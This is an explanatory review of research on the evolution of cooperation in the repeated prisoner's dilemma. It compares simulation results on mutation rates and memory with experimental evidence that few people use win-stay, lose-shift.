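*Evolutionary dynamics of memory-based strategies in repeated and structured social interactions* compares whole sets of rules instead of individual ones. For each set, it gives the threshold of b/c above which players cooperate more than half the time, under weak selection and very rare mutations. In a large population where everyone is equally likely to meet and no one makes errors, the threshold is close to 5 for the four deterministic reactive rules and close to 2.2 for the sixteen deterministic memory-one rules. The threshold falls as players remember more rounds,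 provided the game is likely to continue long enough.

With any errors, repetition gives the four reactive rules no advantage over a one-round game. The sixteen memory-one rules still gain from repetition when errors are infrequent, but at higher error rates cooperation is harder for them in a repeated game than in a single round. The reactive rules are "more robust" only in the sense that repetition doesn't make cooperation harder for them.

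The advantage of reactive rules matters more when players can randomise. Repetition then helps both kinds of rule at moderate error rates, and reactive rules do better when errors are frequent or games are short. The same pattern appears with longer memories, both for players who track only their partner's last few moves and for those who also track their own. This suggests that whether players should attend to their own moves depends on how noisy the world is, although people often take WSLS as evidence that they should when there is noise.

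### Frequent mutation

The results from Imhof and colleagues, from Baek and colleagues and from the 2025 comparison assume that mutations are very rare. Tkadlec and colleagues dropped this assumption and found that mutation enhances cooperation in the donation game. They could simulate only small populations, of 100 players for memory-one rules and 200 for reactive rules, because every player played every other. They also tried deterministic rules with two rounds of memory in a population of 100. Cooperation evolved when it had a low cost, and at intermediate costs only if mutations were neither too rare nor too common. At high costs it hardly evolved.

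Nowak (2026) argues in *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* that the high-cost failures came from the small population. To simulate up to 100,000 players, he had each one choose one random partner per generation, so each plays two games on average. Most players then compare payoffs with another random player and are more likely to copy that player's rule if it earned more. The rest, often about 1%, switch to a random new rule.

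New rules in these simulations are often extreme, because each probability has a one-third chance of being 0.0001, a one-third chance of being 0.9999, and otherwise takes a random value in between.

With memory-one rules in populations of 1,000 and 10,000, Nowak found high levels of cooperation at costs up to 0.997 of the benefit, where each player in a cooperating pair gains just 0.003 of the benefit per round. Cooperation collapsed between 0.997 and 0.998. Population size also had a large effect with two-round memory. At a cost of about 0.95 of the benefit, the median cooperation rate was 54% among 100 players, 97% among 1,000 and 99% among 10,000.

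High levels of cooperation require an intermediate mutation rate. In a population of 1,000 with memory-one rules, a cost of 0.95 and fairly strong selection, players cooperated more than 90% of the time at mutation rates between about 0.0003 and 0.04. At higher rates, random rules arrived faster than selection could remove them.

### Why more mutation helps large populations

Nowak's explanation involves the same two events as the simulations of 1992, the arrival of TFT-like players and the drift towards ALLC.

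A population of defectors can leave defection only after a mutation produces TFT-like rules, so it leaves sooner when mutations are frequent. At a cost of 0.95 and a very low mutation rate, periods of defection lasted about 80,000 generations in populations of 1,000 players and about 270,000 in populations of 100. At a mutation rate of around 0.005, they lasted only a few hundred generations.

Cooperation usually ends when reciprocators become too lenient. In a large population, frequent mutation can maintain a diverse mix of rules, which slows the drift towards ALLC. Among 1,000 players, periods of cooperation lasted about 50,000 generations at a mutation rate of 0.0003, roughly 2.5 times as long as when mutations were very rare. Among 100 players, more frequent mutation only shortened these periods. Simulations that assume very rare mutations leave out this effect because their populations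 almost never contain more than two rules at a time.

Nowak's results do not extend the range in which WSLS works. When he allowed only the sixteen deterministic memory-one rules, with a 0.0001 chance of error, players fell short of the highest possible payoff in every prisoner's dilemma he tried. This fits the earlier results, because his payoffs were whole numbers and the lowest cost in his donation games was exactly half the benefit, the point at which WSLS can no longer resist defectors. Baek and colleagues found that WSLS does well when the cost is lower.

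Deterministic rules with two rounds of memory reached the highest possible payoff in all of these games, either by cooperating steadily or by taking turns to defect. So did memory-one rules with intermediate probabilities. GTFT shows why those probabilities might help. At a cost of 0.95, GTFT players can safely forgive at most 5% of defections, so two of them alternate for about 20 rounds after a mistake. With an error rate of 0.0001, they make a mistake only about once in 5,000 rounds, so the slow recovery lowers their payoffs very little. With an error rate of 0.01, they would make one about every 50 rounds and spend much of the game retaliating. Nowak's simulations also became less successful in some games when the error rate reached about 0.01.

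## Do people use win-stay, lose-shift?

Few people seem to use win-stay, lose-shift (WSLS) when they can see what their partner did. Researchers classed most students in two 1990s experiments as "Pavlovian", mainly because the students kept defecting against a partner who had cooperated. But WSLS players also cooperate after mutual defection, which people rarely do. In twelve later experiments, experienced players cooperated after only about 4% of mutual defections.

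### The experiments that favoured Pavlov

Wedekind and Milinski (1996), in *Human cooperation in the simultaneous and the alternating Prisoner's Dilemma*, had students play both versions of the game. According to the evolutionary biology website Frozen Evolution, they were 58 first-year biology students at the University of Bern who played for money and did not know the theory. Wedekind and Milinski classed 70% as Pavlovian and 30% as similar to generous tit-for-tat (GTFT), and players kept to the same type in both versions. The Pavlovian players did better when both players moved at once, and the GTFT-like players did better when they took turns. Theorists had predicted this because WSLS players have trouble in the alternating game.

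The classification depended on what players did after DC, when they had defected and the partner had cooperated. GTFT players then cooperate, while WSLS players defect, as do grim trigger players and players who always defect (ALLD). WSLS differs from grim trigger only after mutual defection (DD), when WSLS players cooperate. Fudenberg and colleagues point out that Wedekind and Milinski's students rarely cooperated after DD, so they looked more like grim trigger players. At best, they were using a very cautious version of WSLS, and a pair using that version recovers only slowly.

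Milinski and Wedekind (1998), in *Working memory constrains human cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, tested whether the choice of rule depends on memory. Some students played without interruption, while others had to look for matching pairs among 32 cards after each round. Most of the uninterrupted students played Pavlovian (win-stay, lose-shift) strategies, and the rest played strategies resembling generous tit-for-tat (GTFT). The card game raised the share of GTFT-like players. Students who kept to Pavlovian strategies despite the card game earned more in the prisoner's dilemma but did worse at the cards.

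Milinski and Wedekind's explanation is that Pavlovian strategies take more memory, because a Pavlovian player has to combine the partner's last move with their own, while a GTFT player has to remember only the partner's. *The importance of working memory updating in the Prisoner's dilemma* (2015) found that tasks that made people keep replacing the contents of their memory impaired their use of strategies, but tasks that only made them hold something in mind did not. This makes sense for rules that look back one round, because the player has to discard the old round each time.

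Neither result shows that the Pavlovian players would have recovered from mutual defection. If the label "Pavlovian" mostly meant that a player defected again after exploiting a partner, then the card game made students more likely to return a partner's cooperation.

### What people do after each outcome

*Individual Strategy Choice in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (Backhaus and Breitmoser, 2022, revised 2024) pools twelve experiments covering 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probabilities, with more than 1,900 players and almost 145,000 decisions. Players saw each other's actual moves, and the experimenters added no errors. The table shows how often players cooperated after each outcome, alongside what three rules prescribe.

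| | After CC | After CD | After DC | After DD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, first half of session | 94% | 30% | 32% | 6.5% |
| People, second half of session | 97% | 33% | 38% | 3.9% |
| TFT | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| WSLS | 100% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Grim trigger | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

People come closest to grim trigger, except that they sometimes cooperate after the two mixed outcomes. In 2015, Breitmoser found this pattern in four experiments and called it *semi-grim*. They cooperate with probability about 0.9 after CC, 0.3 after CD or DC, and 0.1 after DD.

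The rate after DD was low in eleven of the twelve experiments, between 0.9% and 8.3% in the second halves of sessions. In the other, by Aoyagi and Fréchette, it was 38%, but only nine players went through mutual defection at least five times in the second half. In the pooled data, the rate fell as players gained experience, so practice did not lead them towards WSLS.

Suppose two players both used the average probabilities from the second halves of sessions. After one of them defected during mutual cooperation, about 77% of the time they would fall into mutual defection before returning to mutual cooperation. From mutual defection, they would need about 62 rounds on average to get back to mutual cooperation. This is only a rough guide to real pairs, because the averages combine people who nearly always defect with people who mostly cooperate.

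An average could hide a small group of WSLS players, but not a large one. A WSLS player facing a constant defector is in mutual defection only every second round, and so makes fewer decisions after mutual defection than someone who always defects. Even so, if nobody else ever cooperated after mutual defection, a WSLS share of about 7% would be enough to produce a 3.9% cooperation rate. Other people do sometimes cooperate then, so the true share is probably lower.

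### Asking players for their strategy

Pedro Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette asked players to write down their strategies instead of inferring them from moves. The first draft of their study, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2010), *Strategy Choice In The Infinitely Repeated Prisoners Dilemma*, describes sessions with 246 students at New York University. The students first played for 20 minutes. Before each later match, they wrote down what they would do in round 1 and after each of the four possible outcomes. They still made their own moves, and after each match they saw what their plan would have done. After another 20 minutes, their plans determined their moves in 15 more matches played for money, which gave them a reason to write down what they really wanted to do.

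The payoffs were T = 50, P = 25 and S = 12, with R either 32 or 48. The table shows the students' final plans, where w is the probability of another round.

| Plan | R = 32, w = 1/2 | R = 48, w = 1/2 | R = 32, w = 3/4 | R = 48, w = 3/4 | R = 32, w = 9/10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALLD | 58% | 32% | 41% | 9% | 14% |
| TFT | 6% | 13% | 11% | 33% | 42% |
| Grim trigger | 6% | 36% | 5% | 39% | 12% |
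| WSLS | 0% | 2% | 0% | 2% | 2% |
| Any plan that cooperates after DD | 0% | 9% | 9% | 15% | 10% |

Only three of the 246 students chose WSLS. Another 18 chose a different plan that cooperates after mutual defection, and eight of those 18 chose the plan that always cooperates.

The payoffs alone cannot explain why WSLS was so rare. With R = 32, WSLS cannot deter defection, because T + P exceeds 2R. With R = 48, WSLS against itself is a subgame perfect equilibrium at any w above 0.09, yet only two of the 102 students who played with those payoffs chose it. Grim trigger was the most common plan in both groups.

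WSLS was more common when students could pick it from a list. In a second set of sessions, 182 students chose from a menu of ready-made strategies or built their own plan, and between 7% and 11% chose WSLS, depending on the treatment. Perhaps some people like the rule once they see it described but would not think of it themselves. The published version, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2019), *Strategy Choice in the Infinitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, reports that ALLD, TFT and grim trigger made up most of the strategies chosen.

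Backhaus and Breitmoser object to this method because players use one plan for many matches. A risky move might lose a player a lot in one match, but the loss over 20 matches is predictable, so people may write riskier plans than they would follow move by move. They cite a 2023 experiment by Romero and Rosokha in which players could write plans that included probabilities. When players committed to a plan for 20 matches, their average rate of cooperation after CD was 17%, against 35% in ordinary play. After mutual defection, however, the two rates were almost the same.

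| Source of the figure | Cooperation after mutual defection |
|---|---|
| Twelve experiments pooled, first and second halves of sessions | 6.5%, then 3.9% |
| Fudenberg and colleagues, games without errors, first and second halves | 6.6%, then 8.3% |
| Dal Bó and Fréchette, ordinary play, first and second halves | 5.7%, then 3.5% |
| Dal Bó and Fréchette, written plans in the 2010 draft | 8.5% of plans |
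| Romero and Rosokha, ordinary play | 13% |
| Romero and Rosokha, plans for 20 matches | 14% |

### Games with errors

Errors give WSLS its main advantage, so experiments without them could underestimate how many people would use it. Fudenberg and colleagues had 384 people play a donation game in which each move had a 1/8 chance of flipping. One control treatment had a smaller chance and another had none. Players learned when their own move had flipped, but not when their partner's had. The researchers included a treatment with b = 4c because WSLS is an equilibrium at that ratio despite the errors.

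Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012) fitted 20 strategies to the last four matches of each session. They found no evidence of win-stay, lose-shift in any of the four treatments with an error rate of 1/8. Their method can miss strategies that fewer than about 5% of people use, so a few players could still have used win-stay, lose-shift.

Most cooperators were *lenient*: they waited for a second or third defection before retaliating. With b = 4c, an estimated 20% used tit-for-two-tats, 12% retaliated with two defections after two defections in a row, 16% used versions of grim trigger that waited for two or three rounds with a defection, and 23% used ALLD. In the post-game survey, many people wrote that they had given their partner the benefit of the doubt after the first defection because it might have been an error.

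After an error, lenient players avoid mutual defection, while WSLS players enter it but leave quickly. If Ann and Ben both play tit-for-two-tats and Ann defects by accident, Ben ignores it and they go on cooperating. They lose one round of mutual cooperation, and a WSLS pair would lose two. However, a tit-for-two-tats player never punishes a partner who alternates between defection and cooperation, and Fudenberg and colleagues found that tit-for-two-tats was not an equilibrium in any of their treatments.

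People were also more willing to start cooperating again when there were errors. Fudenberg and colleagues looked at players who had begun by cooperating, had met a defection, and had just defected themselves. With b = 4c, these players returned to cooperation 19% of the time without errors, 47% at an error rate of 1/16, and 32% at 1/8. These figures combine rounds after DC and DD, so they don't give the rate after mutual defection alone. But even the highest is far below the rate at which WSLS players would cooperate after DD.

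### How researchers infer strategies from choices

In most experiments researchers see only moves, and a single match reveals little about a strategy. They usually list candidate strategies and find the mixture that makes the observed moves most likely, assuming that people occasionally depart from their strategy. In the game with b = 4c and frequent errors, Fudenberg and colleagues' estimates imply that people departed from their strategy in about 9% of decisions. A defection after DD is then about ten times as likely from a grim trigger player as from a WSLS player, and four such defections are about 10,000 times as likely. A few rounds of mutual defection are therefore enough to tell the two strategies apart, which no number of rounds of mutual cooperation can do.

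The answer depends on which strategies are on the list. If it contains only ALLD and TFT, everyone will be classed as one or the other, even if nobody uses either. Fudenberg and colleagues found in simulations that their procedure mistook GTFT players for players who retaliate after three defections in a row. When they added strategies with random choices to the list, they concluded that most of the leniency came from longer memory rather than chance.

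Backhaus and Breitmoser give random choices a larger role. They tried 1,046 combinations of deterministic strategies on the games without errors, and none fitted as well as a mixture of three types: people who nearly always defect, and two groups of semi-grim players who differ in how often they cooperate in the first round. They also warn that random strategies based only on the previous round can produce moves that seem to depend on earlier rounds.

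Another approach is to estimate each person's cooperation rates and group similar people together, without starting from a list of strategies. This can find differences that do not exist. Backhaus and Breitmoser simulated 100 people who each toss a fair coin four times, then grouped them by their share of heads. The procedure always found at least three groups, with about 15%, 50% and 85% heads, although every coin was the same. The problem is worst for rounds after CD and DC, because most people play few of them.

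These disagreements are mainly about the mixed outcomes and how many past rounds people take into account. They matter less for WSLS, because the rate of cooperation after DD can be calculated directly from the moves, without any list of strategies. Wedekind and Milinski reached a different conclusion mainly because they relied on what players did after DC.

The length of the matches may matter too. Matches lasted between 1.9 and 8.5 rounds on average in Dal Bó and Fréchette's first sessions, and about eight in Fudenberg and colleagues' experiment. In matches this short, a pair has little time to benefit from recovering from mutual defection. People who played one partner for hundreds of rounds might have more reason to try.

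### Why people keep defecting after mutual defection

Cooperating after mutual defection benefits WSLS players only because their partners do the same. Suppose that Ann and Ben have just defected in Dal Bó and Fréchette's game with R = 48 and w = 3/4. If Ben plays WSLS, Ann can expect to earn 192 points by cooperating now and 176.75 by defecting once more and then following WSLS. If Ben is going to defect forever, she loses 13 points by cooperating once. So if she believes he must be doing one or the other, she should cooperate only if she thinks the chance that he plays WSLS is above 46%. In that treatment, only 15% of the students' plans included cooperating after DD.

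Backhaus and Breitmoser (2021) offer an earlier, psychological explanation in *Inequity Aversion and Limited Foresight in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*. They estimate that people look only one round ahead and dislike unequal payoffs. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a player whose dislike of being ahead is strong enough will prefer 3 points each to a 5–0 win. Each player then does best by matching the move they expect from the partner. Players expect cooperation after mutual cooperation and defection after mutual defection. After a mixed outcome they are unsure, and they vary their moves.

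Their four-parameter model captures 93% of the variation in the behaviour of experienced players who did not always defect. This fit does not establish that people think this way. In the 2024 revision of their other paper, Backhaus and Breitmoser report that the strategies cannot be explained as responses to expected payoffs.

People may behave more like WSLS players when they know less about the game. *Learning to Cooperate Without Awareness in Multiplayer Minimal Social Situations*, by Colman, Pulford and colleagues, reviews experiments dating back to the 1950s in which two people repeatedly press one of two buttons. One button rewards their partner and the other punishes them, but neither person knows this, and some do not know they have a partner. Players typically chose the rewarding button about 75% of the time after 200 rounds.

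Two strict WSLS players would reach mutual reward by the third round, so people were not following the rule exactly. In simulations, Colman and colleagues found that a noisy version of the rule fitted best, with players departing from it less often after a reward than after a punishment. In the experiments, larger groups rarely learned to cooperate.

These players knew only their own last choice and its result, which is all WSLS needs. They also weren't thinking of a partner who might defect next. After mutual defection in the ordinary prisoner's dilemma, people know that their partner has just defected, and most defect again.
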